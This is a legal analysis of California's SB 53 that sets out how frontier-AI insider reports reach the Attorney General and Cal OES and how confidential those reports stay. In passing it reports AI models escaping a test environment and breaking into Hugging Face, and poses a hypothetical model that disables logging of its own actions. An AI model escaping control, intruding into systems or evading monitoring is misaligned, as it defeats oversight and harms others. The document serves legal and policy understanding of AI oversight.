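# Confidentiality of frontier AI insider reports held by California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services

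## What can a frontier AI insider report to California, and to whom?

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a California law that regulates the companies that train the most powerful AI models. It requires them to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report certain serious incidents to the state. It also forbids them to punish some employees for reporting dangers and violations to the authorities. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

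Reports under SB 53 go to two offices. The Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, receives reports from employees. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports from companies and the public. An insider may approach either office, but how much the law protects them depends on their job, what they report and which office they tell.

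### Who and what the law covers

Four definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) largely determine who may report what. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Institute for Law & AI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one, though the list may have grown since then as companies trained newer models.

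*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

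A *critical safety incident* is one of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

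Only the deception case can count before any harm occurs, so the definition leaves out much that most people would call an incident. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the break-in triggered no disclosure rule. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said it fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold.

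The last term, *covered employee*, defines the insider as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." It is unclear how many people this includes. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, since stolen weights can lead to a critical safety incident. A narrow reading could cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. The institute thinks most employees whose work touches AI safety are probably covered, and expects that a court may have to decide.

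The whistleblower chapter in the Labor Code defines two of these terms slightly more broadly. Under its definitions, catastrophic risk can come from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, including one trained with less than 10^26 operations, and theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident even if the only result is loss of property.

### Three kinds of record, and a hypothetical case

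SB 53 can give the state three kinds of records. A *covered employee report* is a disclosure under the whistleblower chapter, and the Attorney General's office receives it for the state.

A *critical safety incident report* goes to Cal OES. A frontier developer must file one within 15 days of discovering the incident, and must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Any member of the public may also file a report. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but the Legislature did not list the filer's name among the required contents.

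Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large frontier developer must also send Cal OES an *internal-use summary* of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. Outsiders have few other ways to learn about such use, because it can begin long before a model is released. All three kinds of record are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone ask to see state records.

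In a hypothetical case, a safety evaluator at a large frontier developer tests models before the company's staff start using them. One model switches off the logging of its own actions in several test runs designed to provoke such behavior. Her finding goes into the draft of the company's next summary for Cal OES, and six people see that draft. An executive then has the finding removed, and the company sends the shortened summary. The evaluator reports the removal to the Attorney General.

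California now holds the company's summary at Cal OES and the evaluator's report at the Attorney General's office. It holds no critical safety incident report. Deleting a finding is not one of the four events that count as a critical safety incident, and the model's behavior doesn't count because it came up in a test built to elicit it.

The executive may not have broken the law by leaving something out, because SB 53 requires a summary of the assessment without prescribing its contents, and every summary omits something. The evaluator's better argument is that SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, in public or to the state. The company could defend itself under the act by arguing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. If that defense failed, the Attorney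 General could sue for up to $1 million per violation. The evaluator is protected even if her argument fails, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe that what she discloses shows a violation.

### Whom an insider may tell

Labor Code section 1107.1(a), which FindLaw reproduces as it stood on January 1, 2026, forbids a frontier developer to gag a covered employee or retaliate against one for disclosures to four kinds of recipient:

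- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The danger doesn't have to involve breaking a law or have harmed anyone yet. An OpenAI safety engineer who foresaw something like the Hugging Face break-in could therefore have been protected in reporting the danger, even though the company had no duty to report such an event. But the engineer would have needed good reason to fear damage on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, which is hard to judge in advance.

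The list does not include Cal OES, journalists or state legislators. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also questions whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority" and whether "Attorney General" means California's or that of the United States. The doubt about Congress is real, but the other is slight, because the same section lets covered employees make these reports through a hotline that California's Attorney General runs, and the US Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway.

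Labor Code section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, fills part of the gap. It applies to employees in every industry and protects disclosures to any government or law enforcement agency, including Cal OES. The Legislature expressly preserved it for employees who are not "covered employees." But the employee must reasonably believe that the information discloses a violation of law, so the section does not protect reports of a danger that breaks no rule.

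| Who reports | A violation of SB 53 | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected at the Attorney General, a federal authority or any other government agency, Cal OES included, and with the right people inside the company | Protected at the Attorney General or a federal authority, and with the right people inside the company; not at Cal OES |
| Other employee | Protected at any government agency, Cal OES included, and with the right people inside the company | Not protected by either section |
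| Contractor | Not protected by either section | Not protected by either section |

The evaluator in the hypothetical case can safely report to either state office because she alleges a violation. Suppose instead that the company had reported her finding in full but kept using the model, and that this broke no promise in its published safety framework. She could then report her concerns to the Attorney General under section 1107.1, but she would have no clear protection for reporting them to Cal OES, which holds the risk summaries. A colleague in the sales department would have no clear protection for reporting to either office.

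The largest gap is that neither section covers contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack their models in search of flaws and to run safety evaluations. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

### The hotline and the portal

SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, which serves workers in all industries, rather than requiring the office to build a new channel. The California Department of Industrial Relations lists the number as 1-800-952-5225 in its notice to employees. Under *Labor Code section 1102.7*, published by Public.Law, the Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation, and must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

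*Dropping a Dime in California* (2010), a blog post on corporate law, describes a recorded message that answered the line and encouraged employees to notify an appropriate government agency. The office may well have changed its practice since then, so it is unclear what a caller hears today. Even if a person answers, a deleted test result is awkward to explain by telephone. The evaluator could write instead, because section 1107.1(a) protects a disclosure to the Attorney General in whatever form she makes it. As of early December 2026, however, the Attorney General does not appear to have opened a dedicated intake form for AI reports.

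Cal OES did have to set up a reporting mechanism, and it runs an online portal. On its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the office says that members of the public and frontier developers can "confidentially submit" critical safety incidents and internal-use summaries there. The act requires a confidential mechanism for the companies' summaries but does not call incident reports confidential, so a member of the public who reports an incident has an assurance of confidentiality from Cal OES but not from the act. The portal is also a poor fit for the evaluator, who has neither an incident nor a company summary to submit.

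The general whistleblower page of Cal OES lists 800-952-5665, which is easy to confuse with the Attorney General's number because only two digits differ. It belongs to the California State Auditor, who takes complaints about misconduct in state agencies and has no role in reports about AI companies.

### How the bill changed, and the law as it stands

The mismatch between the two offices dates from the last weeks of drafting. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was widening SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. Under the version that followed, companies and the public would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, and whistleblowers would have reported to the same office, according to the July 16 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB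 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Any employee of a large developer could have reported a catastrophic risk. The bill would also have barred developers from gagging outside firms that helped them assess or manage such risks, or those firms' employees.

By September 11, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill again, the bill sent incident reports to Cal OES and no longer covered contractors. Its new chapter protected only covered employees, where it had earlier protected all employees. The committee said the bill was narrowed to address opponents' concerns. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) described the late amendments as weakening safeguards that critics had sought. One change did not favor the companies, as the threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

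The change that matters most to the hypothetical case is in how developers must report the risk from internal use of their models. The July version of the bill required them to publish their assessments of that risk on their websites, with redactions where necessary. The September version replaced this with a summary sent only to Cal OES. Outside researchers could have read the published assessments and perhaps noticed that something was missing, but under the enacted law hardly anyone except an insider is in a position to notice.

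No bill passed in 2026 appears to have amended these sections, though the Hugging Face break-in led to calls to amend them. Constantin reported that OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a system of independent AI audits, among the session's most frequently discussed bills. Legislators also sent the governor a bill that changes one section of the Public Records Act, but LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) shows none of SB 53's sections among those the bill would amend.

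In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced next steps toward mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A governor's order cannot amend a statute, so the 2025 statute still determines who may report and to whom.

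### Exempt, confidential and anonymous

In law these three words mean different things, though people use them loosely for any report that is meant to stay secret. To see how much they can differ, suppose the evaluator calls the hotline and gives her name.

The insider's report is *exempt* from disclosure under the Public Records Act, so the Attorney General may refuse a newspaper's request for it. The exemption does not by itself forbid the office from showing the report to someone else.

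Her identity is also *confidential*, at least for a time, because the hotline rule bars the officials who review her call from disclosing it. An official who gave the company her name during the initial review would break the rule, even if no one had made a records request.

Her report is not *anonymous*, because the Attorney General knows who made it. If she had withheld her name, for example by sending an unsigned letter, no official could have leaked it or been forced to reveal it. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to offer covered employees an anonymous channel inside the company, but it does not require the Attorney General to offer one. Even an unsigned letter might not hide her identity from her employer, because a letter about the missing finding would point to the six people who saw the draft.

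The company's own summary is exempt from public disclosure, and the Legislature told Cal OES to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The summary is not anonymous, because Cal OES knows which company sent it.

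## Are the reports exempt from the California Public Records Act?

Yes, section 22757.13(f) of the Business and Professions Code exempts all three kinds of record that the state can receive under SB 53: covered employee reports, critical safety incident reports and internal-use summaries. The state doesn't have to show that releasing a particular report would do harm.

The exemption covers only those records. If an engineer outside the safety team writes to the Attorney General, or an insider warns Cal OES about something that hasn't happened yet, the state must rely on older exemptions to withhold the letter. Those will usually be enough, but they are easier to dispute, and the main one carries a duty that may force the state to reveal the letter's subject.

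### How a records request works

Under the California Public Records Act, an agency must release a requested record unless an exemption applies. The Act covers almost any writing about public business that an agency prepares, owns, uses or keeps, so an insider's letter becomes a public record once it is in the Attorney General's files. If the agency refuses a request, the requester can ask a court to order the release, and the agency must then justify withholding the record.

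The requester's identity and motives do not affect whether an agency must release a record. The California Court of Appeal explained in *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (1999) that this is because an agency that releases a record to one requester must let the whole public inspect it. An AI company could therefore request a report about itself, and the Attorney General could not refuse the company while giving the same report to a newspaper.

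An agency can reveal that a report exists by refusing to release it. An agency that withholds records must say so and cite its grounds, and the California Supreme Court observed in *Haynie v. Superior Court* (2001) that citing an exemption necessarily reveals the general nature of the records. If a company asked the Attorney General for every covered employee report about itself, and the office replied that it was withholding "responsive records" under SB 53, the company would learn that someone had reported it.

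The office could instead answer that any such report would be exempt, without confirming that one exists. Los Angeles County did much the same in *Haynie*, neither confirming nor denying that it had the requested recordings. The court held that an agency's first reply need not list the records it is withholding, partly because a list could show how far an investigation had progressed. A judge can still order a list once the requester sues.

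The Attorney General may also be able to argue that no explanation is required for refusing to release the reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the Public Records Act as a whole and the duty to explain a refusal is part of that Act. No court appears to have ruled on this.

### What the SB 53 exemption covers

Counsel Stack, a legal research service, publishes the current text of section 22757.13. The section's exemption is clearest for the internal-use summaries, because it covers any such summary that a developer sends to Cal OES under the act. The Legislature's digest of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), mistakenly describes these summaries as assessments of risk from "internet use" instead of "internal use", the wording in the enacted text.

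An incident report is exempt if a developer or a member of the public submitted it to Cal OES under the act. The exemption does not cover a 24-hour alert about an imminent risk to life if the developer sends it to the police rather than Cal OES. To withhold that alert, the police would have to rely on an older exemption.

A report is exempt as a covered employee report only if its author is a covered employee and made it "pursuant to" the whistleblower chapter of the Labor Code. The evaluator in the hypothetical case meets both conditions when she tells the Attorney General about the deleted finding. If she sent the same letter to Cal OES, it would probably not meet the second condition, because that chapter does not list Cal OES as a recipient.

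A requester might also argue that a report falls outside the chapter if its author lacked reasonable cause to believe it. A court would probably resist this reading, since it would require the Attorney General to investigate each report before knowing whether it was exempt.

An earlier version of the bill exempted "an employee report", and the CalMatters copy of the digest shows the late amendment that changed this to "a covered employee report". The Legislature made this change when it narrowed the group it protected from retaliation.

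The Legislature may not have noticed that the enacted text limits the exemption to reports from people in certain jobs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes the exemption as covering "whistleblower reports made to the AG", without limiting it by job. But a court would give the enacted text more weight than a committee's summary.

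### Why a court may read the exemption narrowly

In 2004 California voters wrote a right of access to government records into the state constitution. Under article I, section 3, courts must read a law broadly if it furthers access and narrowly if it limits access. When the Legislature passes a law that limits access, it must adopt findings that show what interest the limit protects and why that interest needs protection.

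The finding for SB 53 is in section 6 of the act. Section 6 is not part of any code, so it does not appear with section 22757.13. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) archives the whole act, including section 6. The Legislature's stated reason is that information in the three kinds of record "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident" if the public saw it.

The Legislature's finding does not mention protecting the people who report as a reason for the exemption. Elsewhere, the act bars the Attorney General from compromising the "confidentiality of a covered employee" in annual reports.

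This omission probably doesn't endanger the exemption itself. The finding expressly includes reports from covered employees, and public safety is a good reason to withhold, for example, a description of how a model evades monitoring. The omission matters more if the state tries to extend the exemption. Suppose the state argued that a salesperson's letter should count as a covered employee report because all whistleblowers need secrecy. To agree, a court would have to read a limit on public access broadly, for a purpose the Legislature never stated.

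The state would do better to rely on an older exemption, because the 2004 amendment preserved those already in force, including the ones for law enforcement records. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press adds that the amendment left the constitutional right of privacy intact. The Legislature renumbered the Public Records Act in 2023, but the committee notes that this did not change the law's substance or affect earlier rulings.

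### Complaints and investigations

The most useful older exemption is California Government Code section 7923.600, formerly section 6254(f). It covers records of complaints to the Attorney General, Cal OES and the police, and records of their investigations, regardless of the complainant's job or the company's size.

A complaint is exempt even if no investigation follows. The California Court of Appeal held this in *Black Panther Party v. Kehoe* (1974), after the party and an organization for older Americans asked the state for consumers' letters of complaint about debt collectors. The court found that the letters were exempt because of what they contained. It reasoned that the prospect of exposure discourages people from complaining, and that the public also has an interest in protecting reputations from malicious or unfounded accusations. The plaintiffs still won their appeal, because the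 state had been giving copies of the letters to the debt collectors.

In 2001, the California Supreme Court extended this reasoning to records of investigations. Sheriff's deputies had stopped and handcuffed Elgin Haynie after a caller reported young men with what might have been guns getting into a van like his. They released him without charge, and he asked for the recordings. The court held that records of an investigation are exempt even when there is no prospect of enforcement. But it limited "investigation" to inquiries into whether someone has broken or may break the law. This limit matters for SB 53 because an insider may report a danger that involves no violation of the law.

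The exemption still applies after a case closes, according to *California Public Records Act*, a guide from the First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for public access. The California Attorney General's office also defended the exemption in *Return to Order to Show Cause By Way of Answer to Petition* (2023), a court brief in a dispute over police records. It argued that the exemption protects the office's investigations, except those into certain kinds of police conduct, which another law opens to the public.

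Section 7923.600 has a weakness that the SB 53 exemption lacks. Under section 7923.615, a state or local law enforcement agency must make public the time, substance and location of the complaints it receives, and the facts of the incident. It may withhold a detail only if releasing it would endanger a person involved in an investigation or the investigation itself. The agency can therefore withhold an insider's letter but may have to disclose its substance.

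*Haynie* gives an example of such a release. The sheriff's department refused to provide any records and instead sent a summary of a few paragraphs. The summary did not name the caller but described them as "a neighbor", which could help someone who lived on the street work out who had called.

It is unclear whether this duty applies to a letter about an AI company. The Legislature seems to have had police calls in mind, because the details it listed include the victim's age and any weapons involved. The Attorney General could argue that a tip about a misleading risk summary is a different sort of complaint. But the section refers to "all complaints" that a law enforcement agency receives, and the Attorney General is the state's chief law officer. The question doesn't arise for a covered employee report, because it is exempt from the whole Act.

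### Secrecy rules from other laws

Section 7927.705 of the Government Code lets an agency withhold a record if another state or federal law exempts it or prohibits its release. The California Court of Appeal stressed in *First Amendment Coalition v. Superior Court* (2023) that this section is not an exemption in its own right, so the agency has to identify the other law.

The official-information privilege in section 1040 of the Evidence Code is one possible basis for exempting the reports. It covers information that a public employee acquired in confidence while on duty, and it can apply when the need for confidentiality outweighs the need for disclosure. The case that an insider's report was acquired in confidence is strongest if the office promised confidentiality before receiving it, as Cal OES does on its portal.

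The hotline rule also applies in this way. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the rule protects the employer's name as well as the caller's, so a requester should not be able to learn which company a caller reported during the initial review.

A third law protects information the state gathers while investigating a report. If the Attorney General subpoenaed the company's test logs to check the evaluator's account, section 11183 of the Government Code would make it a misdemeanor for an officer to divulge confidential business information from them. In the 2023 case, the court held that this section could not keep certain police records from the public, because the Legislature had passed a law specifically to make them public. The Legislature has passed no such law for AI companies' records.

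### Names of complainants and the balancing test

If no specific exemption fits, an agency can still withhold a record under section 7922.000 of the Government Code by showing that, on the facts of the case, the public interest in withholding it "clearly outweighs" the public interest in releasing it. The leading example involving people who complain to the government concerns aircraft noise.

In March 1998 the San Jose Mercury News asked the city of San Jose for the names, addresses and telephone numbers of 215 people who had complained about noise from its airport that January. The city had never promised them confidentiality. It gave the newspaper its monthly noise report and offered a list of the date, time and nature of each call, but refused to identify the callers.

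The city feared that exposing complainants would stop people from complaining. It produced letters from a pilots' organization that had been seeking complainants' names, and a pilots' newsletter that celebrated the results of such efforts. According to the newsletter, complaints at another airport had fallen from a high of 450 to 36 in a year. The organization had also warned real estate brokers in writing that homeowners who complained about noise and later failed to tell a buyer about it could face fraud claims.

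The trial judge ordered the city to release the names. The judge said that the public had a strong interest in checking how the city handled complaints, and that the city had no evidence that anyone had intimidated a complainant.

The California Court of Appeal accepted that finding of fact but reversed the order. It held that a court does not need proof that exposure has deterred a particular person, because human experience is enough to show that exposure discourages complaints. The interest in disclosure was minimal because the city had already released everything except the callers' personal details. The newspaper could also find complainants in other ways, such as attending council meetings or canvassing the noisiest neighborhoods.

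An insider at an AI company has more to lose than a homeowner under a flight path, so the argument that disclosure would deter people from reporting is at least as strong here. The other half of the reasoning fits less well, because San Jose published detailed reports every month, while California has not yet published anything comparable about warnings from AI insiders and its first annual reports are not due until 2027. A journalist could fairly argue that the interest in disclosure is much greater when the public knows almost nothing.

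The ruling also protected only the complainants' personal details. Removing those details is enough to hide who complained about aircraft noise, because anyone in the area could have complained about a loud plane at a certain hour. Removing the evaluator's name would do little to protect her, because the report would still contain a finding that only six people saw.

A requester would probably also cite the California Supreme Court's *Long Beach Police Officers Assn. v. City of Long Beach* (2014). The court held that a city could not withhold the names of officers involved in shootings based only on general fears for their safety, and would need evidence about the particular officers. The state could answer that the public needs to know which officers used public power, and that a whistleblower holds no such power. The state's argument seems stronger, but the case suggests that the state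 should bring evidence of retaliation in the AI industry and not rely on human experience alone.

### Four hard cases

The first example is an engineer who maintains a company's data centers and has no responsibility for critical safety incidents. He learns that the company has published a false statement about its safety testing and writes to the Attorney General. The SB 53 exemption doesn't cover his letter, because he is not a covered employee. But section 7923.600 clearly does, because he has complained to the Attorney General about a violation of law. He is less protected than the evaluator in one respect, because the office may have to release the substance of his complaint. If he wrote about a danger that broke no law, a requester could also dispute whether the letter was a complaint.

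An agency has to justify withholding a record, and if a letter is unsigned, the Attorney General may not be able to show that a covered employee wrote it. The contents might help, since a letter that quotes an unreleased risk assessment probably came from someone who works on risk, and a judge could read it in private to decide. But the office has little reason to try to prove this, because a complaint is exempt under section 7923.600 whoever wrote it. The SB 53 exemption would matter only if someone demanded the substance of the letter.

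The exemption is least certain when an insider warns Cal OES about a danger that is not yet an incident. The Cal OES portal has no category for such a warning, so the insider must either write to the agency separately or file it as an incident report.

If an insider files her report as an incident report, its status depends on whether a court reads "report of a critical safety incident" to mean any report filed as one or only a report of an event that meets the definition. If an OpenAI employee had used the portal to report the Hugging Face break-in, a requester could have cited state officials' view, reported by Pho, that the event fell short of the threshold. Courts read exemptions narrowly, which favors the requester. Common sense favors the state, because Cal OES cannot know whether an event qualifies until it has read the report, and people will hesitate to report if they could lose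 the exemption by making a mistake about the definition.

If an insider writes to Cal OES separately, the agency can treat her letter as a complaint, as long as it alleges some wrongdoing. The version of the complaint exemption that the California Supreme Court quoted in 2001 did not include Cal OES. The Legislature added it later, so the older cases give little guidance on what counts as a complaint to a disaster agency. If the letter warns of a danger but alleges no wrongdoing, Cal OES might have to rely on the official-information privilege and the balancing test. It would have a good argument on both, since the warning could help an attacker and releasing it could discourage future warnings. But it would have to make that argument again for each request.

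A journalist may ask for emails or logs about a report rather than the report itself. The SB 53 exemption covers the "report", which doesn't naturally include what officials write about it. Emails in which the Attorney General's lawyers discuss whether a company broke the law are records of an investigation. A log of incoming tips is probably a record of complaints. Emails about hotline staffing or response times are neither investigation records nor complaint records, and the office would struggle to withhold them.

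Emails at Cal OES about a company's internal-use summary are harder to classify. An official assessing the risk described in a summary may not be looking for a violation of law, and in that case the official's email is not a record of an investigation as the court defined it in *Haynie*. Cal OES could reasonably cite its duty to restrict access to the summaries to withhold any passage that repeats one, but perhaps not to withhold the rest of the email.

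| Record | SB 53 exemption | Best alternative ground | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee's report to the Attorney General | Applies | Complaint to the Attorney General | Exempt in full |
| Company's incident report or internal-use summary at Cal OES | Applies | Seldom needed | Exempt in full |
| Letter to the Attorney General from an employee who is not covered | Does not apply | Complaint to the Attorney General | Letter exempt; its substance possibly open |
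| Unsigned letter to the Attorney General | Applies only if the office can show that the author is covered | Complaint to the Attorney General | Letter exempt; its substance possibly open |
| Warning to Cal OES of a danger short of an incident | Unclear if filed as an incident report; otherwise does not apply | Complaint to Cal OES if it alleges wrongdoing; otherwise privilege or the balancing test | Probably exempt, but the least certain |
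| Officials' emails and logs about a report | Does not apply | Records of complaints or investigations | Partly exempt |

### Should the public be able to see the reports?

The press has a serious case for access, because the public cannot judge how the state responds to warnings if it never learns what they were. In *CBS, Inc. v. Block* (1986), the California Supreme Court traced the Public Records Act to a long effort to minimize secrecy in government. It ordered the release of records about people with permits to carry concealed weapons, so that the public could check whether officials applied the law evenly. The same concern would arise if the Attorney General pursued one AI company and ignored a similar tip about another.

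Publicity may matter more here because the state's powers are limited. The Institute for Law & AI points out that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law. If an insider reports a lawful but dangerous practice, public pressure may be the only way to stop it. The Legislature declared in the act that "public-facing information sharing" is a key instrument of transparency.

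One argument for secrecy is that, without an exemption, an employer could obtain the complaint against it through a records request, and insiders would soon stop reporting to the state. In Haynie v. Superior Court (2001), the California Supreme Court similarly warned that disclosure could lead witnesses to stop cooperating and suspects to destroy evidence. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2001) reported that California's newspaper publishers had backed Haynie, who lost his bid for the records. Reports about AI carry a further risk, because a precise account of a flaw in a model's safeguards could help someone exploit it.

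The case for secrecy is stronger for insiders' reports. Blacking out names would often fail to protect the insiders, and the state depends on them for information it cannot get elsewhere. The press can still learn something about how the state performs by requesting records of staffing, procedures and response times, which reveal little about any one report.

The blanket exemption for companies' own filings is harder to defend. Companies don't need secrecy to protect them from retaliation, and the law requires them to file, so disclosure would not stop the reports, although it might make them less candid. The same act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety. The Legislature could have required Cal OES to release incident reports and internal-use summaries with the same redactions,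 instead of exempting them entirely.

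## Must officials keep a reporter's identity secret?

Officials must usually keep a reporter's identity secret, mainly because of two laws that predate SB 53. One protects people who call the Attorney General's hotline, but it may stop applying once an investigation begins. The other, a general privacy law for state agencies, covers letters as well as calls and has no time limit, but it has many exceptions. SB 53 itself allows officials to withhold an insider's report but does not require them to.

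### Why an exemption does not require silence

The Public Records Act allows an agency to withhold exempt records but does not require it to. Under section 7921.500 of the Government Code, part of the reorganized Act in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 473* (2021), an agency may release records covered by the Act's main exemptions unless another law prohibits disclosure.

The San Francisco Public Press, for example, asked for legislative records that might show who had influenced SB 53. The Senate Rules Committee supplied letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Senator Wiener or his staff. Winshell reported that the exemption the committee cited allowed it to withhold such communications but did not require it to.

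The difference matters if an insider learns that an official plans to release her report. In *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012), a teacher sued to stop his school district from releasing records of an investigation into his conduct. The California Court of Appeal held that a person can bring such a suit, but only to stop a release that the law forbids, and the teacher lost. An insider who could cite only SB 53's exemption would probably lose too. She would also have to learn of the release in time to sue, and SB 53 does not require officials to warn her.

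Officials have a practical reason not to show an exempt report to the company. Under section 7921.505, an agency that discloses an exempt record to any member of the public, including a company, generally loses the right to withhold it from everyone else. If the Attorney General's lawyers gave the evaluator's report to her employer to get its response, a newspaper could probably demand a copy. The rule has exceptions, including one for disclosures in legal proceedings.

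An insider's lawyer could also argue that SB 53 contains an implied duty of secrecy. The law lets the two offices send the reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Listing these recipients would serve little purpose if officials could also give the reports to anyone else. But courts read limits on public access narrowly, and a judge may hesitate to find a prohibition that the Legislature did not write down. The provision that lists the recipients also directs officials to weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before they send a report on, but it does not mention the risk to the person who wrote the report.

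### The hotline rule

Labor Code section 1102.7(c) expressly requires the Attorney General, or the agency that receives the referral, to "hold in confidence" what a caller discloses through the hotline, including the caller's identity and the employer's name. If the evaluator called the hotline, the rule would cover her account of the deleted finding as well as her name.

The duty applies "during the initial review of a call," a phrase the section does not define. Under the preceding subdivision (reproduced on Public.Law), the Attorney General refers calls for "review and possible investigation," so the initial review probably ends when an agency decides whether to investigate. Investigators are likely to contact the company soon afterward, so the duty may lapse just when a careless official could do the most damage. The Legislature may have intended this, because investigators sometimes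 have to put specific allegations to an employer. The section neither requires nor forbids them to reveal the caller's identity at that point.

Section 53087.6 of the Government Code, which governs whistleblower hotlines run by city and county auditors, suggests that the gap is real. It has almost the same "initial review" clause, but adds that an auditor who opens an investigation may not disclose who prompted it without that person's written permission, except to a law enforcement agency conducting a criminal investigation. The Legislature would have had little need for this addition if the "initial review" clause applied throughout the investigation.

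The hotline rule also fits poorly with written reports, because its text refers throughout to "calls" and "callers." The rule took effect in 2004, and FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows its text unchanged as of January 1, 2026. The evaluator could argue that a letter to the hotline's staff is information disclosed "through the whistleblower hotline," particularly if she called first and the staff asked her to put the details in writing. That argument would be much weaker for a letter sent to the Attorney General's general address. She faces an awkward choice, because a technical finding is easier to explain in writing but the express duty of secrecy covers telephone reports.

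Read literally, the confidentiality duty might not cover a call reporting a danger that breaks no law. The duty covers calls received "pursuant to subdivision (a)," which describes calls about possible violations of law or of a company's fiduciary duties. SB 53 separately allows covered employees to use the hotline to report catastrophic dangers, but the Legislature did not amend the older section to match. A court would probably reject the literal reading, because the Legislature can hardly have meant to invite insiders to call and then deny them the confidentiality other callers get. SB 53 also instructs courts to construe it liberally.

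The hotline section sets no penalty for an official who breaks the rule. The caller might still be able to sue under section 815.6 of the Government Code, which makes a public body liable when its failure to carry out a mandatory duty causes the kind of injury the duty was meant to prevent. A person protected only by an exemption has no such claim, because an official who releases an exempt record has not failed to carry out a duty.

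### The state's general privacy law

The Information Practices Act of 1977 fills much of the gap because it protects personal information about anyone, whatever their job and however they contacted the state. It applies to state agencies, including the Attorney General's office and Cal OES. Section 1798.24 of the Civil Code forbids these agencies to disclose personal information in a way that links it to the individual, unless a listed exception applies.

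The Act defines personal information broadly, to include a person's name, employment history, and "statements made by, or attributed to, the individual." The evaluator's whole letter is therefore her personal information. An official who told her employer, without her consent, that she had written it would probably violate the Act. She could sue the agency for her actual losses, including mental suffering, and an agency employee who broke the rule intentionally could be fired.

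Several exceptions weaken this protection. An agency may share personal information among its own staff when their duties require it, and with other agencies for some purposes. It may disclose the information in response to a subpoena, after a reasonable attempt to notify the person. It may also disclose it if it finds compelling circumstances that affect someone's health or safety. It would be hard to explain why protecting the public required telling a company who had complained, though an official handling a report about a catastrophic risk might be tempted to stretch the health and safety exception that far.

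One exception covers disclosures "pursuant to" the Public Records Act. SB 53 exempts a covered employee's report from that entire Act, so an official who chose to publish the report could hardly claim to be acting pursuant to the Act. A letter from an employee who is not covered lacks this protection because the Act still applies to it.

The privacy law also gives people a right to see records about themselves, so the executive who removed the finding could ask the Attorney General for any record that names him. The agency may withhold information about a complaint or a suspected civil offense if releasing it would compromise the investigation, and it may withhold the identities of people who provided information. Again, the agency is permitted to withhold these details but not required to, so the evaluator would have to rely on the Act's general ban on disclosure for any duty to withhold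 them.

Several other secrecy rules protect the reporter even less. The Evidence Code lets the government refuse to identify an informer in legal proceedings, but this privilege belongs to the government, which can choose not to use it, and it covers only people who report violations of law. The rule on subpoenaed business information does prohibit disclosure, but it protects the company's secrets, not the name of the person who led investigators to them.

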